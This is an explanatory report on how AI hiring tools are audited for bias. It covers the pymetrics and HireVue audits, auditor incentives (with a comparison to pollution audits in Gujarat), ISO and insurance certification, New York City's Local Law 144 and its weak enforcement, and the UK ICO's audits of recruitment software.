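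The Northeastern team may still have done its work correctly. It checked that each model had passed a test on the reference group, and the people who apply for a particular job can differ from that group. Wilson and colleagues had warned that they could not directly audit how representative the group was. They were partly reassured by pymetrics' statement that it retested models on real applicants and replaced any that failed, but the audit did not cover those retests. The later figures suggest that the retests missed some models or came too late for many applicants.

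### The trade from the inside

Most audits never become public, so the best account of ordinary practice comes from auditors. Schiff, Kelley and Camacho Ibáñez interviewed 34 people in seven countries between April and August 2022 for *The emergence of artificial intelligence ethics auditing*. The interviewees worked for 23 organisations, 18 of which audited other companies, while the rest had internal auditing roles. More than half of the organisations were start-ups.

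The audit firms' clients mostly wanted to prepare for regulation, especially the EU's AI Act, which was still a proposal. Fear for their reputation came second, often after a public outcry. Some had better reasons as well. One auditor said that companies that began out of fear soon realised they did not want to use poor models. But few had set money aside for AI ethics. Another auditor asked why companies that talked about it had no budgets for it, and blamed the lack of clear rules.

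The expected regulation also shaped what auditors examined. They concentrated on bias, privacy and explainability, for which technical tests exist, and paid much less attention to other principles. An audit could last from a few weeks to more than a year, and the auditor and client often renegotiated its scope during the work. Auditors spent most of their time with data scientists, engineers, lawyers and risk managers, and sought out members of the public in only a few cases. ORCAA did better than most audit firms in this respect, because it interviewed groups representing job candidates.

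Almost every audit ended in a technical report, which almost always stayed inside the client's organisation. Many auditors had no measure of an audit's success, and some were intrigued by the question because they had never thought about it. Several of the systems that one auditor had examined were no longer in use when a second audit was due.

Many of these auditors also worked as consultants. Several built new versions of a client's model to make it fairer or more accurate, and one said they enjoyed telling a client that removing 20 features had made a model far less discriminatory. Improving a model this way may help job applicants more than a critical report would, but it compromises the auditor's independence at the next audit. External auditors hoped to be hired again, and some interviewees said they might not be doing "true" auditing.

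Clients also lacked the basic records an audit needs. Many could not say where their data had come from, which models used it or who had made the important decisions. Some had no list of their models, and AstraZeneca likewise had no inventory of its AI systems. "Our clients are nowhere near ready to perform audits," one auditor said. Auditors therefore spent much of their time persuading companies to start keeping records.

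Schiff and colleagues see AI auditing as a young, developing trade, and they credit auditors with turning vague rules into usable procedures. That assessment is fair, but auditors have an interest in calling for regulation because they would gain from laws requiring companies to hire them. The auditors' complaints about missing records are more convincing, since they have no obvious reason to describe their own customers as unprepared. The interviews took place before ChatGPT appeared and the AI Act became law, so clients may keep better records now.

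### Which audits had consequences

In *AI auditing* (2024), Birhane, Steed and colleagues looked for evidence that audits had changed anything. They collected 341 academic audit studies published from 2018 to 2022 and examined selected audits by journalists, campaign groups, law firms, governments and consultancies. They counted many kinds of consequence, from press coverage to fines and withdrawn products.

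Journalists had the most visible effect. Their investigations contributed to a settlement in which the US Department of Justice required Facebook to stop using one of its tools for targeting housing advertisements. Campaigners and lawyers acting for affected people also won changes. Foxglove, a British legal non-profit, helped stop the Home Office from using an algorithm to sort visa applications. Academic audits seldom had an obvious effect when published, though a few, such as the *Gender Shades* study of facial analysis software, later led companies to improve their products.

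Birhane and colleagues found little clear impact from the three consultancies they examined, ORCAA, Eticas and BABL AI, though they credit ORCAA with some indirect influence on White House policy. They think the audit of HireVue was too general to support specific demands for change, and they object that HireVue commissioned it and set its scope.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to consultancies. Journalists publish investigations hoping for a public reaction, while a consultant may persuade a client to withdraw a bad model and then be bound by contract to say nothing about it. Journalists can also pick the worst cases. But as with internal audits, outsiders cannot judge how much good the work does because it is secret. Birhane and colleagues also found that the type of auditor mattered less than the audit's goals, its scope and how the auditor communicated the result.

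### How the fee affects the findings

An auditor can please a client without lying. The client picks the auditor, negotiates the scope and often controls what the public sees, so a friendly result can come from small decisions that each seem reasonable. Larkfield, the imaginary company that scores CVs, could ask three firms for proposals and hire the one that planned to leave out Larkfield's riskiest feature, and that firm could then truthfully report that it had found nothing wrong.

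An auditor who hopes for future work from a company also has a financial reason to be lenient. HireVue's press release said that the company and ORCAA would continue to collaborate, though there is no evidence that this affected ORCAA's findings. Suppose Larkfield's auditor makes a profit of £5,000 a year from the company and expects to keep the contract for four more years if the report is mild. A harsh report would cost the auditor £20,000. If there is a 1% chance that someone will expose a softened report, and exposure would cost £500,000 in lost business, the expected cost of softening it is only £5,000. An honest auditor would still write the harsh report, but would expect to be £15,000 worse off.

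Engler argues that financial auditors face stronger checks than AI auditors do. Investors notice when a company collapses after its auditor approved its accounts. When the payments company Wirecard collapsed, its auditor, Ernst & Young, suffered for having missed an alleged $2 billion fraud. Professional standards also limit what an accountant can leave out, and negligent auditors can be sued. Discrimination by an algorithm harms people one at a time, and most of them never find out, so a lenient AI auditor runs much less risk.

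Voluntary audits also attract an unrepresentative group of companies. O'Neil told The Markup that lawyers often turned her down because a company that discovered a problem it could not fix would lose "plausible deniability". A developer that expects to pass has less to fear, so published audits probably make the industry look better than it is.

### An experiment with pollution auditors

There is good evidence from factories that changing these incentives can make auditors more honest. The Indian state of Gujarat required its more polluting plants to have a yearly audit by an outside firm, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different system (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). They randomly assigned 233 of 473 plants to the new rules and left the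 others under the old ones for comparison.

The new rules made several changes at once. The researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each plant, and a central pool paid every auditor a fixed fee. Independent engineers then repeated the measurements at some of the plants, a procedure called a back-check. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors routinely filed false reports. They reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, when the true figure was 59%, and many of their readings fell just below the limit. Auditors working under the new rules were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard. Some audit firms worked under both systems in the same period and reported more truthfully under the new one, which suggests that incentives mattered more than the auditors' character.

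In response, the plants cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations on average, or about a fifth of the typical variation between plants, and the worst polluters made the largest cuts. The trial cannot show how much each change contributed, because the selected plants received all of them together.

In Larkfield's case, random assignment would remove most of the £20,000 that a harsh report costs the auditor, because a mild report would no longer secure the next contract. If back-checks raised the chance of exposure from 1% to 20%, the expected cost of softening the report would rise from £5,000 to £100,000. A central pool could also charge developers according to their revenue, so a company with ten staff would pay less than a large one.

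Back-checks would work best for the measurable parts of an AI audit. A second auditor with the same model and test CVs should get nearly the same impact ratio, much as a second engineer should get a similar reading from the same chimney. The developer would have to keep a copy of the model version used in the first audit. An interview about whether managers take fairness seriously is harder to repeat, and two honest auditors could reach different conclusions from the same answers. Gujarat also had a legal limit for each pollutant, but ethical principles seldom specify comparable limits.

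Random assignment requires enough competent auditors. Rumman Chowdhury, founder of the audit firm Parity, told The Markup in 2021 that only about 10 to 20 reputable firms reviewed algorithms. A firm that specialises in hiring software might do a poor job of auditing a medical model. Assignments could be limited to auditors with the right expertise, but in a narrow field that might leave only two or three, and developers would soon know them well.

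The largest difference is that the law required Gujarat's plants to be audited, and a regulator with the power to penalise them read the reports. A developer who buys an audit voluntarily can refuse to join a pool that might send a strict auditor. The Northeastern contract shows that a willing company can reduce its influence over an auditor without a law, by paying before the findings and granting a right to publish. But pymetrics still chose its auditor, and nobody repeated the auditor's work until Bommasani and colleagues examined the applications years later.

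### What a certificate means

Since those early audits, standards bodies have tried to give auditors common rules. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and procedures an organisation uses to control its AI. It requires a company to write an AI policy, assess risks and effects on people, give staff clear responsibilities, audit itself and correct what goes wrong. The standard lists 38 controls, and a company may omit those that do not apply if it explains why. Several large developers have obtained certificates, including Anthropic in January 2025.

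ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, covers the firms that issue these certificates. It sets out what their auditors need to know about AI and how much time an audit should take. It builds on older, general rules for certifiers, which forbid a certifier to advise a client on a management system it certifies. A certifier that follows these rules cannot mix auditing and consulting in the way Schiff's interviewees described. National accreditation bodies check the certifiers, partly by watching them at work. This check is weaker than a Gujarat back-check, because the certifier knows that someone is watching and nobody repeats the audit independently. The client also still chooses and pays the certifier.

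A certificate under ISO/IEC 42001 shows that an organisation has a working system for managing AI within the scope stated on the certificate, but not that any particular product is fair, accurate or safe. Larkfield could have a sound procedure for assessing bias, follow it carefully, decide that a small gap between men and women was acceptable, and keep its certificate. The company sets its own objectives and decides how much risk it will accept, so two certified companies may hold themselves to quite different ethical standards. A certificate also provides little evidence about parts of the business outside its scope, or about a model that the company releases between yearly visits.

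Companies can easily claim more than an auditor has established. BABL AI's *Summary of Bias Audit Results* (2025) concerns a soft-skills assessment from Harver, another hiring-software company, and its compliance with a New York City law on such tools. The accompanying public summary says that the findings indicate compliance, "ensuring that our tools are fair and unbiased", but testing a few group selection rates cannot ensure that. HireVue's publicity made a similar overstatement four years earlier, which suggests that more formal audits have not stopped companies from exaggerating the results.

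### Credentials, accountants and insurers

Training could relieve the shortage of people who understand both auditing and AI. In 2025, ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, introduced an AI auditing credential for people who already have an audit qualification. BABL AI and the non-profit ForHumanity also train auditors. A credential gives a small developer some way to judge whether an auditor is competent. However, it does not change who pays the auditor, and a short course cannot teach the employment law, medicine or statistics that a particular audit may need.

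Accountants are already subject to much of the professional discipline that AI auditors lack. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) sets the framework for SOC 2 reports, in which an accountant examines a company's controls in areas such as security and privacy. The accountant must be independent of the client and can lose their licence for serious misconduct. HireVue had a SOC 2 report, and ORCAA relied on it when candidates' representatives worried about leaked videos. But the framework has no criterion for fair hiring, so an accountant could confirm that Larkfield protects applicants' data without checking whether it treats applicants equally.

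The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an American start-up that launched publicly in 2025, combines certification with insurance. Its standard, AIUC-1, covers AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. Companies that meet the standard after an outside audit can buy insurance against losses their agents cause. An insurer that accepts a lenient audit may have to pay for the failures the auditor missed, so it has a reason to want strict audits. The scheme resembles the compulsory insurance that some AI practitioners in Britain had suggested, but it is voluntary.

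The insurer's interest matches the public's only where a failure leads to a claim. A rejected applicant who never learns why the software gave them a low score is unlikely to sue, so their loss costs the insurer nothing. AIUC also has a commercial reason to set a standard that the companies it hopes to insure can meet. A standard that was too easy would eventually lead to large claims, but a new insurer may sell policies for years before that happens.

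## New York City's bias-audit law for hiring tools

Certificates and insurance are voluntary, so a developer that expects a bad result can skip them. New York City requires one kind of audit. Since 5 July 2023 it has enforced Local Law 144, which forbids employers from using certain hiring software unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) calls it the world's first law to require such audits of commercial software. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) wrote the detailed rules and enforces them.

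### Which tools the law covers

The law applies to software that uses machine learning, statistics or similar methods to score, rank or classify candidates for a job or promotion. The output must also "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) lists three ways to meet this condition: the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached on other grounds.

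Whether the law applies therefore depends on how an employer uses the software. If two New York employers rent Larkfield's CV-scoring software, one that interviews whoever scores highest needs an audit, while one that gives the score the same weight as education and experience does not. Each employer decides for itself whether its use is covered, and applicants have no formal way to challenge that decision.

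For *Auditing Work*, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) read the 46 comments that DCWP received in its final consultation on the rules. Campaign groups often asked DCWP to drop the "substantially assist" condition, warning that employers could use it to declare themselves exempt. Companies wanted to keep the condition, and it stayed. Some of the researchers were not neutral, because they had taken part in the consultation on the campaigners' side.

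### What the auditor calculates

The auditor calculates the share of each group that the tool selects, with groups defined by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined. The auditor then uses these rates to calculate impact ratios, as pymetrics did in its own tests.

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 200 | 80 | 40% | 1.00 |
| Women | 200 | 50 | 25% | 0.625 |

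The women's ratio is 25 ÷ 40, or 0.625, which is below the customary threshold of 0.8. To reach 0.8, the tool would have to select 64 women (32%) instead of 50.

Local Law 144 sets no pass mark, however. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.625 and keep using the tool, although other laws against discrimination still apply. The law's supporters expected that publishing the results would let job-seekers avoid biased tools and push employers towards fairer ones.

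Many tools score candidates and leave the selection to the employer. For these, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scored above the median of the whole sample. This can miss a large disparity because employers set their own cut-offs, an objection that Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) raise in *Auditing the Audits*. If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, for example, the impact ratio is 1. But if the employer interviews only the top 20 candidates, and 15 of them are men, the selection rates are 15% for men and 5% for women, and the ratio is 0.33.

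The auditor may also leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. This exclusion was meant to avoid misleading results from tiny samples, but Wright and colleagues found that it removed 20% of the ratios in the audits they read, mostly those for Indigenous groups. The audit does not cover age or disability. Cen and Alur point out that the rules also leave the auditor to decide how to access the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

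### What the employer must publish

The employer must post a summary of the latest audit on its website and tell candidates in the city that it will use the tool and what the tool assesses. Candidates can ask for another form of assessment, but the employer doesn't have to offer one unless a different law requires it, as disability law may. Nobody has to send the audit to DCWP, and the city keeps no public collection of audits.

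Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, so a single violation lasting a year would cost $547,500 at the top rate. The law does not specify whether a violation means one tool, one applicant or one job advertisement, so employers cannot tell how much they are risking. Applicants cannot sue under the law.

### The employer's duty and the developer's data

All these duties fall on the employer. Most employers rent their hiring tools from a developer, which trains the model and often holds the data. But the developer "is not responsible for a bias audit of the tool", according to DCWP guidance that Groves and colleagues quote. The city had little choice, because many developers are outside its jurisdiction. Employment law also tends to hold employers responsible for hiring decisions, whatever software they use.

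When an employer commissions its own audit, the auditor may be unable to get the data. One auditor told Groves and colleagues that "our only adversarial or third party was the vendor" and described having to be aggressive to get what the audit needed. Others said non-disclosure agreements between employers and developers had also been an obstacle. An employer that discovers a problem also has to persuade the developer to fix it, because the law places no obligations on developers.

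The developer can instead commission an audit and share it with its customers. This would suit Larkfield, which could pay for one audit rather than deal with a different auditor for each customer. But Larkfield would then choose and pay its own auditor, as HireVue did. The law requires the auditor to have no financial stake in the employer or the tool, but an ordinary audit fee does not count as a stake.

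### How pooled data can hide a disparity

The rules let an auditor combine data from several employers that use the same tool. Suppose the employer in the first example pools its data with two larger employers, whose selection rates are equal.

| Employer | Men selected | Women selected | Women's impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 of 200 (40%) | 50 of 200 (25%) | 0.625 |
| B | 120 of 300 (40%) | 120 of 300 (40%) | 1.00 |
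| C | 200 of 500 (40%) | 200 of 500 (40%) | 1.00 |
| All three | 400 of 1,000 (40%) | 370 of 1,000 (37%) | 0.925 |

Employer A can publish the last line. Its applicants will see a ratio of 0.925 and have no means of discovering the 0.625.

Pooling data across employers has a legitimate purpose, because a small employer may have too few applicants for a meaningful result. If only ten women apply, one more selection raises their rate by ten percentage points. But Gerchick and colleagues often could not tell how much of an employer's own data an audit contained, and they found identical results in audits that different employers had posted. One audit firm, DCI Consulting Group, did the analysis for reports on HireVue tools from JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington, and those reports probably shared some of it. The rules may well allow this. An employer with enough applicants could still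 publish its own figures beside the pooled ones, which would remove most of the objection.

When there is too little real data, an auditor can use test data. About 16% of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected used it. In at least one case, the auditor generated applicants' scores with a random-number function. Random scores average about the same for every group, so such an audit would show little bias even if the tool was biased against real applicants.

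Missing data is a more common difficulty. In 83% of the audits, some applicants had not given their sex or race. Suppose the tool selects 80 of 200 men and 70 of 200 women, a ratio of 0.875, but another 50 applicants did not state their sex. If *s* is the number of women known to have been selected, *n* the number known to have applied and *x* the number of applicants of unknown sex, the women's true selection rate could be anywhere from

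*s* / (*n* + *x*) to (*s* + *x*) / (*n* + *x*).

The women's rate here could be anywhere from 70/250 to 120/250, or 28% to 48%, which is 0.7 to 1.2 times the men's 40%. Gerchick and colleagues made this calculation for the published audits and found that 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. They accept that the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. If these applicants instead resemble the known ones, the figure falls to 28%, which still leaves more uncertainty than ratios published to three decimal places suggest.

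### Looking for the audits

Wright and colleagues tested whether job-seekers could find any of this information. In October and November 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to half an hour on each. The researchers checked what the students had found and emailed the employers in case the search had missed anything. In total, they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers then advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit.

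Researchers found no audit for about 95% of these employers, which does not prove that those employers broke the law. An employer may not use such a tool, may have decided that the law does not cover its tool, or may have posted its audit somewhere obscure. It may also be ignoring the law, or have paid for an audit and hidden the result. Outsiders can therefore count the employers that comply but not those that don't, which Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One said it had stopped using the tools for jobs in New York.

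The sample came mainly from employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it provides little evidence about warehouses or restaurants. The students also did not apply for jobs, so they would have missed any notice employers sent only to applicants. Neither limitation affects the finding that the documents were hard to use. Trained students often clicked through 17 or more pages without success, and none of the reports contained enough explanation to help someone decide whether to apply. Even a reader who understood the impact ratio would not know whether the employer's human recruiters were any fairer than the tool.

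The published audits looked good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. But auditors interviewed for the companion study by Groves and colleagues said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fell below that line, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Auditors who also sell repairs have a reason to report problems. Even so, employers have a clear motive to hide a poor result, because a published ratio of 0.625 could help an applicant's lawyer. If the city had a 1% chance of taking action in a given year, the expected fine for a single continuing violation would be about $5,500 at most, far less than a discrimination lawsuit could cost.

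Gerchick and colleagues later examined a larger set of 116 audits, from 44 reports published up to November 2024, and found that 53% contained at least one ratio below 0.8. This figure counts audits with any low ratio, whereas the 2.3% from Wright and colleagues (nine of 386) counts individual ratios. The reports that Wright and colleagues read had about 30 ratios each. If every ratio had a 2.3% chance of being below 0.8, about half of such reports would contain at least one. Gerchick and colleagues found low ratios only in comparisons involving race, not in those by sex alone. Some of these low ratios may reflect small groups and chance, which is another reason to treat a ratio below 0.8 as a signal for investigation.

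Employers were also slow to repeat their audits. Of 25 reports from 2023, Gerchick and colleagues could find a 2024 successor for only 13.

### What the auditors said

Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 auditors and other experts between July and December 2023. Most liked the law's aims but thought it worked badly. They disagreed about what an auditor was. Some believed an auditor who advises a client is no longer independent, while others said they could not do a good audit until they had helped the client organise its data. A few early audits were done by another department of the same employer, which makes them hard to call independent in any ordinary sense.

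The rules also left room for abuse. They gave almost no guidance on how to sample the data, and one auditor said that "we could very easily pick rows that would give stellar results". The auditor added that the firm would never do this, but readers of the published report could not check. Some auditors guessed applicants' race or sex from their names, although the rules forbid it. One client had no data on sex and assumed that half its applicants were women, because women make up half the population.

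One auditor said that clients who saw a bad result for the first time went through something like "the stages of grief", beginning with the hope that they had sent the wrong data. Several auditors thought the law had done some good at this point by making companies write down what their tools did and giving staff outside the technical teams a reason to ask about them. The auditors earned more from wider advice than from the audits. Computing the ratios may become cheaper still, since the audit firm Eticas has built software to automate much of it (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025, *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*).

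### The Comptroller's audit of the city

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit of DCWP. It covered the law's first two years and described the department's enforcement as "ineffective". Timko and Schmidt discuss the audit in detail in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. They write for DCI, the audit firm that produced the repeated HireVue results and would gain business from stricter enforcement.

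DCWP mostly waited for complaints. It received two in two years, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). To see why, the Comptroller's staff made 12 test calls to 311, the city's telephone line for public complaints. Only three reached the right place. Operators sent eight callers to the state labour department and told another to complain to the employer. DCWP's website had no clear instructions for complaints about hiring tools either, and the agency had never looked into why it received so few.

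Better telephone operators would probably not have changed much, because candidates normally learn about a hiring tool from the employer's notice. If an employer posts neither a notice nor an audit, candidates have nothing to complain about, so people outside the company are least likely to see the worst breaches.

DCWP once looked for problems without waiting for a complaint. It reviewed 32 companies that researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union had listed as having published audits, and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, concerning the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and the way employers had posted the results. A full investigation might clear some of the employers. Because all 32 companies had published something, neither review could reveal an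 employer that had ignored the law completely.

The Comptroller's staff found that DCWP's reviewers did not consult the city's Office of Technology and Innovation, which could have advised on the audits, or follow the department's formal investigation workbook when deciding whether companies complied. They also concluded that the law allowed DCWP to investigate on its own initiative, which would mean that the department chose to rely on complaints. Wright and colleagues had written in 2024 that the law gave DCWP no such powers.

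DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources had led it to rely on complaints. The first point is weak because a department that rarely looks for violations is unlikely to find them. The second is more reasonable because proper investigations would take staff away from other work. DCWP accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to train staff, track complaints, consult the technology office, and ask employers for interviews and demonstrations of their tools. However, it declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a way to find offenders without complaints, or to investigate all the potential violations the Comptroller's staff had found.

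These refusals matter more than the promises, because with two complaints in two years, even a perfect complaints system would have produced almost no cases. Reviewers who knew what to look for found the 17 potential violations among companies that DCWP had already checked, which suggests that a small amount of expertise can make a large difference. An enforcement body needs enough staff time to choose employers to check and someone who can read a table of impact ratios and ask where the numbers came from, but it doesn't need to be able to rebuild a hiring model.

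### Changes in 2026

DCWP has since gained a new head, Sam Levine, a former consumer protection chief at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's warning to clients, reports that he had made algorithmic decision-making one of the department's early priorities. Mayor Zohran Mamdani has expanded the department's budget and staff, and it has a new research and analytics division. This at least partly answers the complaint about resources. But the department has also taken on personalised pricing, hidden fees and subscriptions that are hard to cancel, so the new staff will have to divide their time between these and hiring tools.

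New York City Council's *A Local Law to conduct a study and publish a report* (2026) requires a study of how algorithmic tools, including those covered by Local Law 144, affect employees.

Federal policy may be moving the other way. According to *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026), a federal memo of June 2026 argued that enforcement based on disparate impact, meaning unequal results without proof of intent, contradicts the main federal law on job discrimination. If federal agencies follow this view, employers will have less to fear from publishing a low impact ratio and less reason to improve it.

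### Proposed amendments

The simplest repair, on which the researchers largely agree, is for employers to file their audits in a standard format with the enforcing agency, which would publish them in one place. Gerchick and colleagues also want employers to register an audit before they start using a tool and to keep old audits online, because some employers had overwritten the previous year's report. The agency could then see whose audit was out of date without waiting for a complaint.

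A register would not catch employers that claim to be exempt. To cover them, Wright and colleagues would define the law's scope by the software's purpose. Any tool that reduces applicants' data to a score or ranking would need an audit, however much weight the employer said it gave the result. The law would then cover both of Larkfield's imaginary customers. More employers would have to pay for audits, including some that barely look at the scores, but they could avoid the cost by switching the scores off.

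Wright and colleagues also suggest a minimum impact ratio, though they admit that any figure would be arbitrary and blunt. A minimum would attach consequences to the audit's result. It would also give employers a stronger reason to choose favourable data, so it would be risky without the tighter rules on evidence that Gerchick and colleagues propose. These include ranges that allow for missing data, measures that reflect employers' real cut-offs, and a clear statement of whose data was used. Some legal protection for employers that publish honestly, known as a "safe harbour", might reduce the temptation to hide a bad result, but it would be hard to design one that does not also protect employers that continue to discriminate.

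Groves and colleagues want professional standards for auditors, a definition of independence and an oversight body like the one that supervises American financial auditors. They would also place audit duties on developers, and one of their interviewees proposed making developers publish the audits of every employer that uses their tools. New York City may not be able to impose this on a company based elsewhere, but it could put pressure on the company by forbidding employers to use a tool whose developer will not give the auditor the data.

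## The British data regulator's audits of recruitment software companies

Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), sent its own auditors to companies that make hiring software, whereas New York City waited for complaints. The ICO audited several developers and suppliers between August 2023 and May 2024 and published the combined results that November in *AI tools in recruitment* (2024). The report covers software that searches databases for likely candidates, scores CVs and written answers, or assesses people through games and interviews. It excludes tools that read emotions from video and tools that use generative AI.

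### Consent, and the power behind it

The companies took part voluntarily. Section 129 of the Data Protection Act 2018, *Consensual audits*, lets the ICO check whether a company follows good practice with personal data if the company agrees. Under section 146, the ICO can also make an audit compulsory by issuing an "assessment notice". According to the ICO's *Assessment Notice Audit Process Manual*, staff can use these notices when they have identified high risks or a company repeatedly fails to comply. The law firm RPC says in *ICO consults on revised data protection enforcement procedural guidance* that a company that defies a notice may face a penalty.

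In its general guide to AI audits, the ICO says that it chooses organisations by risk, using complaints, reported data breaches, news stories and the amount and sensitivity of the data they hold. It also considers volunteers and organisations it could learn from. The recruitment report does not give the number of companies or the reasons for choosing them, so readers cannot tell how typical they were. A company with a lot to hide could have declined an audit, although refusing a regulator that might return with a notice is presumably harder than refusing a consultant.

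### From a finding to a recommendation

The auditors examined the same ten areas at every company, including how it trained and tested its AI, how it checked for bias, what it told candidates and whether people reviewed the software's output. They read policies, design documents and system specifications, and interviewed the staff responsible for privacy and for the AI. The ICO lists no tests of its own on the software, so the method was closer to AstraZeneca's audit than to the Northeastern team's audit of pymetrics.

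One company, for example, kept a large database of potential candidates and stated publicly that it held each profile for a year. The auditors found that the company restarted the year whenever it updated a profile, and so kept most of the database indefinitely. Data protection law forbids keeping personal data for longer than necessary. The auditors therefore recommended that the company review its retention periods and stop extending them with each update.

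Under the ICO's usual procedure, a company must accept, partly accept or reject each recommendation and write a plan covering how and when it will act and who will be responsible. The auditors made 296 recommendations and added 42 advisory notes. The companies rejected none of the recommendations, accepting 97% in full and 3%, or about nine, in part.

That is a high rate, but many of the recommendations were for fuller records, clearer contracts or regular reviews, which do not threaten a company's business. A few could have been expensive. The auditors told some companies to stop using sensitive data and delete it permanently if they could not find a legal justification for holding it. The ICO does not report whether any company had to do so.

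### What the auditors found

Some tools let recruiters filter out candidates with certain protected characteristics, the traits on which British law forbids discrimination. One company guessed people's gender and ethnicity from their names and profiles, then let recruiters include or exclude people based on those guesses. The company had not itself tested its search tool for bias. An outside firm had, but only with artificial data, a shortcut that some New York auditors also took.

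Other developers made similar guesses for a better reason, to check their tools for bias. The ICO objected that candidates often did not know about this, that developers often had no legal justification for it, and that the guesses were not accurate enough to test for bias. The guesses worked only for broad categories such as "white", "black" and "Asian", and could not cover traits such as disability.

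Wrong guesses about ethnicity can also make a biased tool look fairer than it is. Suppose a tool passes 500 of 1,000 white applicants and 350 of 1,000 Black applicants, an impact ratio of 0.70. The developer guesses ethnicity from names and assigns 20% of each group to the other, whether they passed or failed. The measured ratio is then about 0.81.

| Guessed group | Actual members | Passed | Selection rate |
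|---|---|---|---|
| White | 800 white, 200 Black | 400 + 70 | 47% |
| Black | 800 Black, 200 white | 280 + 100 | 38% |

The developer would calculate a ratio of 38/47, or 0.81. The tool would then meet the four-fifths rule, which many of the audited developers used as their minimum.

Most developers had considered the minimum personal information they needed, but some collected far more. They copied details from millions of profiles on social media and job networking sites and combined them into databases for recruiters to search. The people in these databases rarely knew they were included. Most developers also reused candidates' information to train and test their software, and many could not show that this was compatible with their original purpose for collecting it.

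Responsibility was often unclear too. Under the law, a "controller" decides why and how to use personal data and has most of the duties, while a "processor" follows the controller's instructions. Several developers called themselves processors when they were controllers, and some tried to pass all responsibility to the employers. One had built its database before it had any customers, so no customer could have told it what to collect. Another's privacy policy referred candidates to the employers' policies, which referred them back to the developer's. Unlike New York's law, British law let the ICO hold developers responsible for their own decisions.

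The auditors also read the companies' impact assessments. The law usually requires a company to write one, analysing the risks to people, before it uses a tool like this. Some companies had written theirs just before the audit. One had not reviewed its assessments since 2019, despite several significant changes to its software.

The ICO has given two rather different accounts of its overall findings. In its report, it said that many companies monitored accuracy and bias, but that some did not test accuracy properly. One developer had relied on its tool being "at least better than random", though the tool gave only indicative grades, which recruiters could change. In its entry for an international privacy award, *GPA Global Privacy and Data Protection Awards 2025 Entry Form* (2025), the ICO wrote of "a startling lack of compliance" and of judgements "little better than estimation or guesswork".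 The ICO had reason to be dramatic in an award entry and tactful in a report on companies that had volunteered, so the truth may lie somewhere between the two accounts.

### Practices worth copying

One developer gave each employer a separate version of its software, trained only on that employer's candidates. It collected no more than ten years of job history and let candidates choose whether to give demographic details, which it used only to check for bias. An optional survey like this eases the conflict between the privacy and fairness promises on Larkfield's website, but some candidates will not answer. A developer of game-based tests kept the results of those who didn't as a separate dataset and ran its checks on that as well.

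At some companies, specialists in psychological testing compared the scores of demographic groups after each recruitment campaign. Others reviewed a random sample of grades together with every grade that a recruiter had changed, which takes little work and shows where the software and its users disagree. Larkfield's existing staff could do this and run an optional survey. A separate model for each customer would be harder, because a small employer has too few applicants to train or test one.

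### Whether the companies acted

The ICO's accounts of how the companies responded do not quite match. Its report says that it followed up with certain companies where serious risks remained, and confirmed that they "had undertaken work towards" its recommendations. In a news release on the same day, the ICO (2024) said it had confirmed that the companies had implemented the recommended actions, but the release quotes one of them as saying it was still "actively working to implement" its plan. By mid-2025, the award entry claimed that the companies had acted on every recommendation.

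All of this could be accurate if the companies finished the work in the months after the report. But the ICO has not published what it checked or how many recommendations it checked. The companies scored the audits 9.0 to 9.7 out of 10 for improving their understanding and helping them reduce risks. These scores show that the auditors were helpful, but not that the software became fairer.

### What employers did with the tools

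Between March 2025 and January 2026, the ICO went on to talk to more than 30 employers that had agreed to take part. It reported the results in *Recruitment rewired*, which it describes as "not an audit or investigation", and concluded that many employers were probably letting software make decisions about candidates without meaningful human involvement.

This exposed a gap in the earlier audits. The auditors correctly recorded that the developers had designed their tools to support human recruiters. But an audit of a developer cannot show whether its customers use the product as intended, and employers have a strong reason not to. In the ICO's *Key findings*, a chapter of the employers' report, one company receives around 10,000 applications for 100 places. A recruiter who spent three minutes on each would need 500 hours, or about 13 weeks full-time. The ICO found the tension between speed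 and human judgement most noticeable when employers rejected people.

Employers who thought a person was making the decisions had not put in place the safeguards the law requires for automated decisions, though many had ordinary procedures for challenging a rejection. Many had not fully assessed whether their use of the tools was fair. A few regularly checked the outcomes for bias and made sure the developer had tested for it. The ICO examined procedures, not what happened to applicants, so its findings cannot show how many people lost a chance of a job.

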